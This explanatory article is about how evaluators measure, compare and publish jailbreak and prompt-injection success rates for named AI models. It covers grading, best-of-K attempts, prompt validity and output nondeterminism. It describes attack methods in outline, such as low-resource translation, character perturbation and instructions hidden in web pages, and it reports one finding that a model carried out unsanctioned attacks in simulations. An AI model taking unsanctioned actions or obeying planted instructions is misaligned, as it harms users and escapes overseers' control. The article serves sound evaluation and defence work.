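# What evaluators should verify before publishing vulnerability rates for named AI models

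## What is a vulnerability rate, and who publishes one?

A vulnerability rate is the share of test cases in which an AI model's safeguards failed. Safeguards against harmful output include training that teaches the model to refuse, filters that scan requests and answers, and account measures such as suspending a user. To measure the rate, an evaluator (whoever runs the test and publishes the result) sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it complies. Much of the research literature calls the result an "attack success rate". When the evaluator names the model, the rate is also a public statement about a product and the company that develops it.

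Red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, traditionally looked for examples of what could go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift from examples towards rates, which researchers use to claim that one system is safer than another. They argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims.

### One test, step by step

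For example, an evaluator might want to know how well a chatbot, Model X, resists requests for help with fraud. She writes 100 test prompts, each containing one harmful request. She records the test conditions: the model version, whether she reaches it through the public website or a programming interface, the settings, the safeguards in force, the date, and anything else that could change the output. Then she sends each prompt once, which gives her 100 attempts, each made up of a prompt and the model's answer. If she had tried every prompt ten times instead, Model X might have complied on a later try with some prompts it refused at first.

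Next, a grader decides which of the 100 answers count as failures. The grader can be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the answer contains "I cannot help") or another AI model. Here the grader marks 30 answers as failures, so the evaluator publishes a vulnerability rate of 30%.

*ACTR* (2026), a paper on making models safer across languages, gives the usual formula for a vulnerability rate. Each test prompt scores 1 if the response fulfils its malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses, and the rate is the average score over all the prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the responses in that paper.

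Real answers can't always be scored as simply one or zero, because a model may decline a request and then give away half of what the user wanted. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) put 250 prompts to each of seven models. For the same set of answers, the pooled failure rate was 29.1% when partly and fully harmful answers both counted as failures, and 2.6% when only fully harmful ones did. Model X's invented 30% could therefore have been near 3% if only its fully harmful answers had counted.

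Changing the grader can change the figure even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that translate the harmful request into a language with little training text. These attacks scored a mean of 96.0% when the grader was a keyword rule and 2.7% when it was an AI model following written scoring instructions. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which kind of grader produced it.

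### Existence proofs and rates

An existence proof shows that a failure can happen, not how often it does. One confirmed failure is enough. If Model X has written a fraud script and somebody competent has checked that it works, then Model X can write one, even if it refuses a thousand later requests. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term for much of red teaming, and they value the practice for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, is an existence proof about four chatbots. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed its trials were too few to compare them.

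A vulnerability rate is a claim about frequency, so the test prompts have to fairly represent the kind of request the evaluator is describing, and there have to be enough of them to limit the effect of chance. The evaluator also has to know how often the grader errs and record the test conditions, because the rate may apply only to one version of the model on one day.

A model with no failures in a test may still have a vulnerability rate above zero. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced harmful content on none of 73 prompts. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to account for chance in sampling, ran from 0 to 5%, so a model that fails one time in twenty could have produced the same result. For the invented example of 30 failures in 100, the same method gives a range of roughly 22% to 40%, without accounting for a grader's mistakes.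 In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied its flagship model, OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a public contest in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways. Every model failed many times on every behaviour, so existence proofs do not distinguish between them. But the rate at which participants succeeded varied more than fourfold, from 1.47% of chats with the most robust model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, to 6.49% with the least robust, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

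An existence proof is weak evidence for choosing between products. GAO concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. If every system fails sometimes, one more failure does little to show whether Model X is worse than its competitors. But one confirmed failure may be all the developer needs, since a grave enough harm justifies a repair before anyone has measured a failure rate.

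### Who runs the tests

Evaluators want different things from a vulnerability rate. An evaluator's interest in the result suggests which mistakes they will be slow to notice, though it doesn't prove they are biased.

Academic groups depend on publishing papers. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues had experts assess by hand how four chatbots answered questions about abusers who use phones, trackers and shared accounts to control a partner. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, and was runner-up for a distinguished paper award, according to NYU's *AI advice in the real world*. Alarming results in a field like this are easier to publish than reassuring ones. A group that presents a new attack wants a high rate, while a group that proposes a defence wants a low rate on the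 same models to show that its method works.

Government institutes have public money and often better access than anyone else outside the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and compared it with American and other Chinese models. A poor result for a Chinese model is politically convenient in Washington, where the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended building an American alternative in a joint report on Chinese models. That is a reason to examine such a figure closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone distorted it.

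Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, so reporting a low figure helps keep that collaboration going. AISI nevertheless reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Auditors such as GAO depend less on the developers' goodwill, but they answer to legislators, who listen more readily to dramatic findings.

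Security vendors have conflicting incentives. They sell protection, which a high vulnerability rate helps advertise, but they also sell services to the developers they test, who prefer a low rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's report on how well the model can attack computer systems, thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security throughout this work". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors of Gray Swan's contest. Such cooperation allows deeper testing, since a developer can give testers access that the public lacks, but it also gives the vendor a reason not to upset a customer.

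Campaign groups and newsrooms get attention from publishing these rates. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots and found that eight would help plan such attacks. A high rate makes headlines and strengthens the case for regulation, but campaigners can also use one company's low rate as an example to the others.

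Developers also test their rivals' models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports Anthropic's finding that Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on software in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. Those percentages measure how well the models attack software, so they are not vulnerability rates, but Anthropic also found that relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3, so evidence that the Chinese model is both capable and poorly guarded supports Anthropic's approach. The finding may well be right, but developers' figures for competitors' models are the ones that most need independent confirmation.

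### What a name adds

An evaluator could publish the invented result without naming the model, as "one widely used chatbot failed on 30% of prompts", and researchers would learn nearly as much about the attack. Naming the model lets readers compare companies, and they do so whether or not the test was designed for that.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often five models followed hostile instructions planted in documents. The mean rates were 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer, so part of the gap between them may be a difference between model generations, and the rates are not a reliable ranking of the three companies. Claude Sonnet 5's rate also varied by category. It was between 0% and 5% in four categories, so it must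 have been considerably higher elsewhere to average 10.7%.

Figures often lose their qualifications when they are repeated. The Russian technology site iXBT covered the study by Prakash and colleagues under the headline *86% ответов ИИ-чат-ботов на вопросы о преследовании и цифровом насилии оказались небезопасными* (2026), or "86% of AI chatbots' answers to questions about stalking and digital abuse turned out to be unsafe". In the article itself, 86% is the share of answers that were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Its figures for unsafe answers alone are 55% for GPT-4o, 65% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for Aimee, a chatbot for survivors of abuse. Even if every answer from the fourth chatbot was unsafe, the average would be below 74%, assuming that all four answered the same questions. A hurried reader may therefore wrongly associate GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an 86%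 rate of unsafe answers.

Buyers and their advisers act on such comparisons. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the research director of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, warned against rushing into large or expensive models after the institute tested named models on questions about public services. That test measured accuracy, but a vulnerability rate for safeguards can influence purchasing decisions in the same way.

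Developers evidently think names matter. Seven of the 22 models in Gray Swan's published table remain anonymous at their developers' request. All seven sit between ninth and eighteenth place, so any ranking of developers drawn from the table is incomplete in the middle.

An error in a vulnerability rate does more harm when the model is named, because people can use the rate to choose between products. Suppose a bank buys Model Y instead of Model X because Model Y scored 25% and Model X has a published rate of 30% on the same test. A reviewer later finds that the grader wrongly flagged ten harmless answers from Model X, whose rate should have been 20%. The developer of Model X has lost a contract to a product that did worse, and the bank is using the model with weaker safeguards.

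### Four duties

Anyone who publishes a vulnerability rate for a named model is responsible for rerunning the test, documenting it, submitting it for review, and correcting the rate if it proves wrong.

A rerun repeats the same test under the same recorded conditions. AI models' output is usually partly random, so the same 100 prompts might produce 30 failures in one run and 24 in the next. An evaluator who has run the test only once cannot tell whether a five-point gap between two companies' models would appear again in a rerun.

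Evaluators have to document a test while it is running. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They add that the resulting problems often can't be fixed afterwards unless the evaluator logged the data in fine detail. An evaluator who didn't record the model's version or its answers usually can't recover them later.

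In a review, someone with no stake in the number examines the method and the claim, ideally before either is published. Review is needed mainly because evaluators have mixed interests. Even an entirely honest vendor or campaign group may stop checking once it gets the result it expected.

Evaluators should correct errors they find after publication. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and added a public list of changes two days later. One change corrected figures in three sections that had used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

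## What does a published rate actually claim?

The invented 30% for Model X describes 100 answers. An evaluator who publishes it is usually also making a claim about answers Model X hasn't given yet, because those matter to a reader choosing a chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, using a medical trial as a comparison. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would also live longer on the new treatment is an inference, and calling the treatment superior is a judgement, because it may cost too much or have worse side effects.

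Statisticians call the quantity they want to know the estimand, and the number they get from a sample the estimate. In the trial, the estimand is three-year survival among everyone who might take the drug. For a vulnerability rate, Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to define the estimand with a threat model, which in computer security describes the attackers and what they can do. Their threat model specifies what counts as a success, which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each, and the conditions they work under, such as their access to the model. The evaluator also has to say how to combine the results of separate attempts into one verdict on each prompt.

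On this account, a reader can compare two rates if they have the same estimand and each is a valid measurement of it. Evaluators of AI models have published comparisons of rates with different estimands, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Enrolling more patients would not make those survival rates comparable.

### 392 attempts against one

The main example in the position paper comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. Their own method, which generates many answers under many different settings, succeeded on 89% of the test prompts. The rival method, which adds a string of characters found by searching for one that makes the model more likely to comply, succeeded on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

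Chouldechova and colleagues reread the description of the experiment. Huang and colleagues had tested the rival method by running 500 steps of the search and then taking a single answer from the model. They had tested their own method with 49 combinations of settings and taken eight answers under each, for a total of 392 answers per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the grader judged that one. The 0.89 for their own method is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 for the rival method is a one-attempt rate.

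The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. If the model complies with a prompt with probability p on each attempt, it refuses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it refuses all K of them with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt at a prompt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A best-of-392 test therefore almost always records a failure for a prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100.

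The published figures can't show whether the rival method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings that the search produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

They also ran their own experiments on the 7B and 13B versions of the same model. They used Huang and colleagues' 100 prompts and sampled 49 answers to each prompt under each of the 49 combinations of settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 almost throughout, but the best-of-49 rate rose as they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

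A model's best-of-49 rate can rise while its one-attempt rate stays the same. If a model always complies with two of ten prompts and never with the other eight, both rates are 20%. If it complies with each of the ten 20% of the time, its one-attempt rate is still 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 from something like the first case towards the second. It became less likely to comply with many of the prompts, but there were fewer that it would never comply with. Most of the extra vulnerability, which Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings, came from combining random output with a rule that counts only the best result.

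A second rerun tested a baseline from a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, who tried 17 attack methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per prompt for each method. For the baseline, they sent each unmodified prompt once. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest baseline compliance rate in the study, 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. They counted a prompt as a success if any of its 50 answers complied, and got a rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others below 0.6.

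They used a different grader from the original study, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable either. A temperature of 2.0 is also twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried, so we can infer little from the result about how the model behaves at ordinary settings. But it shows that plain repetition is a strong attack, and anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new method should first check that the method beats plain repetition.

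### What counts as one failure

"Best of K" can itself mean several things, depending on how the K attempts differ from one another. Researchers have published each of the rates in the table as an "attack success rate". The table follows the definitions that Chouldechova and colleagues collected.

| Rate | The evaluator counts a prompt as a failure if the model complies |
|---|---|
| One attempt | the only time she sends it |
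| Best of K, same prompt | at least once when she sends it K times |
| Best of K, different settings | under at least one of K combinations of settings |
| Best of K, different attacks | with at least one of K disguised versions of it |
| Best single attack | with whichever one attack did best across all the prompts |

Papers sometimes use the same name for different rates. Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack on each prompt, while an earlier paper by Yu and colleagues used it for the rate of the best single attack. The rate for a best single attack also depends on whether the evaluator chose that attack using the prompts in the reported results or a separate set. An attack that ranks first among many on one set of prompts probably does so partly by chance, and will tend to do worse on new prompts.

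The denominator matters just as much. In Gray Swan's contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.47% of chats. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, puts its rate at 100% of behaviours. A headline writer could truthfully use either figure.

### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Commercial developers now publish rates at several values of K. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces figures from a chart that Anthropic released with that model in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The attacks were mainly prompt injections, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

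VentureBeat wrongly printed these figures as Opus 4.5's results "in coding environments". In the model's system card, Anthropic defines rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests agents that use software tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark. The coding results are far lower. They are in a separate part of the card and come from a different Gray Swan product, an automated attacker that adapts as it goes.

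| Test of Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Highest number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, fixed set of attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% (200 attempts) |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% (200 attempts) |
| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% (200 attempts) |
| Computer use, standard thinking | 0.7% | 28.6% (200 attempts) |

(The coding and computer-use figures are for the model without additional safeguards.)

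A careful reader could have caught the mistake from VentureBeat's own article, which says Opus 4.5 improved roughly sevenfold in coding over Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 70%. That fits the 10.0% in the system card but not 63.0%. The article also has a table that puts Opus 4.5's 4.7% in the same row as 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, a figure from outside companies' tests before OpenAI patched the model. The article later warns that such differences in method make direct comparison difficult, but a buyer who looks only at the table will think one product is about nineteen times as vulnerable as the other.

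Even with the right label, it isn't completely clear what the rate measures. Anthropic charts the tool-use benchmark twice in the card, first for instructions hidden in outside data and then with direct attacks by the user added. Adding the direct attacks raised every model's rate. The chart Willison copied is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either version.

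### Why 63% and not 99%

The three tool-use figures are more informative together than separately. Suppose every attempt on every case in the benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding. The probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, in ten attempts and 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%, in a hundred. The published figures are 33.6% for ten attempts, which is slightly lower, and 63.0% for a hundred, which is much lower.

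The most likely explanation is that some cases are harder to break than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 never fails in 37% of cases and fails on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. Its rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as published. Other mixtures would also come close, so the cases may not fall into two such groups. But some must be much harder to break than the average, or a hundred attempts would have broken nearly all of them.

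Similar attacks may account for part of the gap. The attempts in this benchmark use a range of attacks rather than one repeated prompt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks from the contest, spread over 44 behaviours, and Anthropic says those in its test had proved effective against several models. If many of the attacks in a batch rely on the same trick, a case that resists one will tend to resist the others, and later attempts will raise the success rate less than the formula assumes. Because of the selection, 4.7% is also the success rate of one attack from a library of proven ones, and an attacker starting from nothing would probably do worse.

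Other tests show how much attack success rates can vary between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), automated attackers made 50 attempts on each of 21 scenarios against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three in which they never succeeded. An average over all 21 describes few of them well. A company considering the model for a particular task would learn more from the result for the most similar scenario.

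Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how this variation governs the best-of-K rate. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, the best-of-K rate is then approximately

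1 − C × K^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When many prompts have a chance close to zero, α is small and the rate climbs slowly.

The formula is useful for predicting how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. With 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts, Feng and colleagues predicted the best-of-1,000 rate to within 1.7 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points because it assigns zero chance to any prompt that never succeeded in 100 attempts. A prompt with a true chance of 1 in 500 will probably not succeed in 100 attempts, but it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

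The same problem limits what anyone can say about Opus 4.5 beyond a hundred attempts. If 37% of the cases are unbreakable, the rate will stay at 63%. If the rate instead follows Feng and colleagues' formula, fitted to the figures for ten and a hundred attempts, it will reach roughly 79% at a thousand. The published figures don't rule out either outcome, so an evaluator who has measured up to a hundred attempts shouldn't make claims about a thousand without stating the assumption behind them.

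### Safer by how much?

The choice of K also changes comparisons between products, even when the evaluator uses the same K for all of them. On the chart that Willison copied, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% at one, ten and a hundred attempts. Its rate was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 at one attempt, but only 1.5 times at a hundred. The ratio shrinks as K grows because the weaker model's rate gets close to 100% first, while the stronger model's rate still has room to rise. A claim that one model is "twice as safe" as another is therefore meaningless without the number of attempts.

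The ranking can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The simpler method, which randomly changes letters and capitals in the request, had a lower success rate at one attempt but was ahead by 15. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, against 75.2% for the more elaborate method. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. A model that is slightly vulnerable everywhere can look better at one attempt than a model with a few bad weaknesses, but much worse at a hundred.

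Anthropic's more recent figures compare models at the same number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates for Opus 5, a newer model, of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, scored 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. The comparison still comes from a developer whose own product did best. The fair comparison between Opus 5 and an earlier Opus model is with Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark. Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts comes from a different benchmark, so the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% doesn't show that the risk fell by a factor of 17.

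A model's vulnerability rate can also vary widely from one use to another, so no single figure describes the model as a whole. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, reported that no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

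Comparing developers through their own documents is harder still, because they choose different tests. VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Anthropic gave rates for Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks against its connectors, which link the model to outside services. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, it divided each model's successful attacks by the number of attacks that model encountered, so the denominator differed between models. This was reasonable, because a less capable model may never reach the page containing the attack. But it means that one model can have a higher rate than another despite falling for fewer attacks.

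### Do the test prompts ask for anything forbidden?

Two rates can have identical threat models on paper and still mislead, because the prompts may not match the threat model. If an evaluator says she is measuring compliance with forbidden requests, her prompts have to ask for forbidden things. (Her grader also has to recognise a forbidden answer, which is a large subject of its own.)

The 160 prompts written by Chu and colleagues show how this can fail. They wrote ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. When they sent each prompt once, with no attack, the eight models complied with 31% to 52% of them. In some categories, the rate was 80% to 94%. Either models with safety training were refusing almost nothing in those categories, or the prompts weren't harmful.

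Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. It's hard to see what policy answering either one would break.

They then compared each of the ten "political activities" prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. Under that policy, users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including by generating campaign materials aimed at particular groups. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

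Most of the borderline prompts are faulty because they begin "Can you" and give no details of the campaign. One, for example, asks for help building an AI system for political lobbying. A model that replies "Yes, what is the campaign about?" has answered a question about its abilities without producing any propaganda. Some replies gave general advice, which might count as facilitating, but it was too basic to be much use. The one prompt that is a clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Meta's Llama 3 refused it in the sample answers that Chu and colleagues released.

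Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as striking because OpenAI explicitly prohibits the category. But only eight of the ten prompts are violations even if all seven borderline ones count, so a rate above 80% must include some answers to prompts that violate nothing. A model could score 90% by answering every prompt except the one clear violation.

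The audit is one team's reading of a vague policy, and it covers only one of 16 categories in detail, so it doesn't show that the other prompts are as poor. Another reader might place several of the seven borderline prompts on one side or the other. But if an evaluator keeps them in the test without deciding where they belong, the result depends on how her grader interprets "facilitate".

Weak prompts also spoil comparisons between kinds of harm. Evaluators often report that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this may be like giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in the other. The comparison means very little if somebody made up ten questions for each topic instead of using a fair sample of what real users ask.

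Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a guide from a maker of testing software, advises evaluators to start by sending the prompts with no attack, which takes little effort. If the model already "fails" on many of them, the prompts or the grader may be faulty. The model may also be unsafe, so someone still has to check the prompts against the policy, preferably before seeing which ones the model answered.

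### Attackers do retry

Some researchers would reply that best-of-K rates are the realistic ones, because real attackers don't give up after one refusal. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can automate thousands of attempts and run them in parallel. On this view, the one-attempt rate is misleading because it makes models look safer against determined attackers than they are.

This is a good argument for measuring best-of-K rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't deny that such rates can be legitimate. But it doesn't justify comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-attempt rate, because an attacker who can try 392 times with one method can also try 392 times with the other. Promptfoo calls best-of-K a valid threat model and objects only to unacknowledged mismatches.

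The right K also depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a government that tries thousands of variations on a single target. The one-attempt rate is more relevant to the phishing campaign, and a best-of-K rate is more relevant to the government. Retrying is also risky, since a developer may suspend an account that sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times.

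Best-of-K rates also rest on the assumption that the attacker can tell which of the K answers worked. An attacker who plants instructions telling an agent to send him a file will know when the file arrives. But if he asks for dangerous technical instructions that he doesn't understand, he may get one correct answer among 50 and be unable to identify it. Huang and colleagues addressed this by having a scoring model choose the answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly compared with letting the grader choose. The scoring model, though, had the same kind of training as the grader, which is more help than most attackers would have.

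For a named commercial model, it is sensible to publish the rate at several values of K, as Anthropic does, and to use the same values for every model compared. If an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, Promptfoo suggests also reporting the median number of attempts it needed. Two methods may both reach 80% success within 50 attempts, but the one that usually succeeds on the third attempt is more dangerous.

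### Before testing starts

An evaluator should settle all this before she sees any results. If she chooses K afterwards, she can choose the one that makes the gap between two companies look widest, perhaps without admitting to herself that she is doing so. And if she drops doubtful prompts afterwards, she will know which model benefits. Writing down the estimand in a single sentence is a good test of whether she has one. For Model X and its competitor Model Y, the sentence might be:

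"For each model, we will estimate the share of requests for help with fraud that lead to a failure at least once when an ordinary user sends the same request ten times. The requests are sampled from real cases, and a failure is help that meets our written definition. The estimate applies to the public version of each model, at its default settings and with its usual safeguards."

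## How many reruns does a rate need?

After defining what she wants to estimate, an evaluator has to decide how many prompts to send and how many times to send each one. Commercial models rarely answer the same prompt the same way every time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. If they did, one attempt per prompt would be enough.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones. At temperature zero, the software instead always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

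Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested repeatability by sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable test, although different wording doesn't always mean a different verdict, since a model can refuse the same request in ten different ways.

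The underlying cause is rounding. On a calculator that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If you add the two 0.4s first, you get 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Computers keep many more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last few.

That order can change between requests because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software does its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. Users still get varying answers because they can't control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that changes in server load are the main reason nearly all such services are inconsistent. An evaluator's results can therefore depend on how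 many other customers are using the service at the time.

Usually these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the response then builds on the new token. If the two tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", a refusal may become a failure. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the effect can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark that ignores it.

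Factors other than batching can also change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone to study caching, in which a server saves its work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it later. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and offers a "seed" setting to help them track such changes. A seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't affect the rounding.

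*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise barely affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that firmly refuses a request will probably refuse it again in a rerun. Verdicts are most likely to change on prompts where the model was close to complying.

### Five successes in ten

Monteuuis and colleagues used a published method to generate an attack prompt for an open model. The prompt worked in 5 of 10 attempts, although the method's reported success rate was 80%. They suspected that published rates were inflated and began their study.

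Ten attempts are too few to show that. The exact 95% interval for 5 successes in 10 attempts is roughly 19% to 81%, which just includes 80%. The two figures also measure different things. The 50% is how often one attack prompt worked over repeated attempts. The 80% is the share of harmful requests on which the method succeeded, and it came from a different model. A method could find a working prompt for 80% of requests even if each of those prompts worked only half the time. Some drop in the success rate on reruns is also to be expected, because the method keeps a prompt after a single success, which may have been lucky.

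Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attack methods against five models that anyone can download, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and repeated each attack with five random seeds. The graders were two versions of Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 points.

The fall disappeared completely at a grader temperature of zero, so all of it came from the grader giving different verdicts on the same material, rather than from unreliable attacks. At the highest grader temperature, with ten verdicts required, one method's rate fell from 86% to 32%.

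Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row throws out real failures along with false ones. If the grader correctly flags a harmful answer 90% of the time, that answer has only a 35% chance of getting all ten. Without independently checked answers, nobody can say how many of each the rule throws out, so the fall in the rate doesn't prove the researchers' claim that rates based on one verdict are too high.

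The paper is also inconsistent about how many prompts it used. One passage refers to a set of 10, while the appendix gives confidence intervals based on 1,000. With five seeds, each configuration had either 50 or 5,000 cases. Even if every case were independent, an 80% rate would have an interval of about 67% to 89% with 50 cases and 79% to 81% with 5,000. The smaller set seems more likely, because the researchers cite its size as part of the reason the rate in one configuration varied by 50 points between seeds. The grader effect appeared in all 11 configurations, so it is probably real, but its exact size is much less certain.

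In another experiment, the noise came mainly from the attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports three runs of the same automated attack against the same unprotected model. Agreement between the runs' lists of successes averaged 0.62, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. When the researchers graded one run's saved answers twice, taking the majority of several verdicts each time to make the grader steadier, the two sets of verdicts agreed at 0.926. An evaluator can find out which source of noise is larger in her own test by rerunning some prompts and regrading some saved answers.

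### More prompts or more attempts?

Suppose she has n prompts and makes K attempts at each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the mathematics for test scores in general. For a vulnerability rate, it comes to

variance of the rate = (between-prompt variance)/n + (mean within-prompt variance)/(nK).

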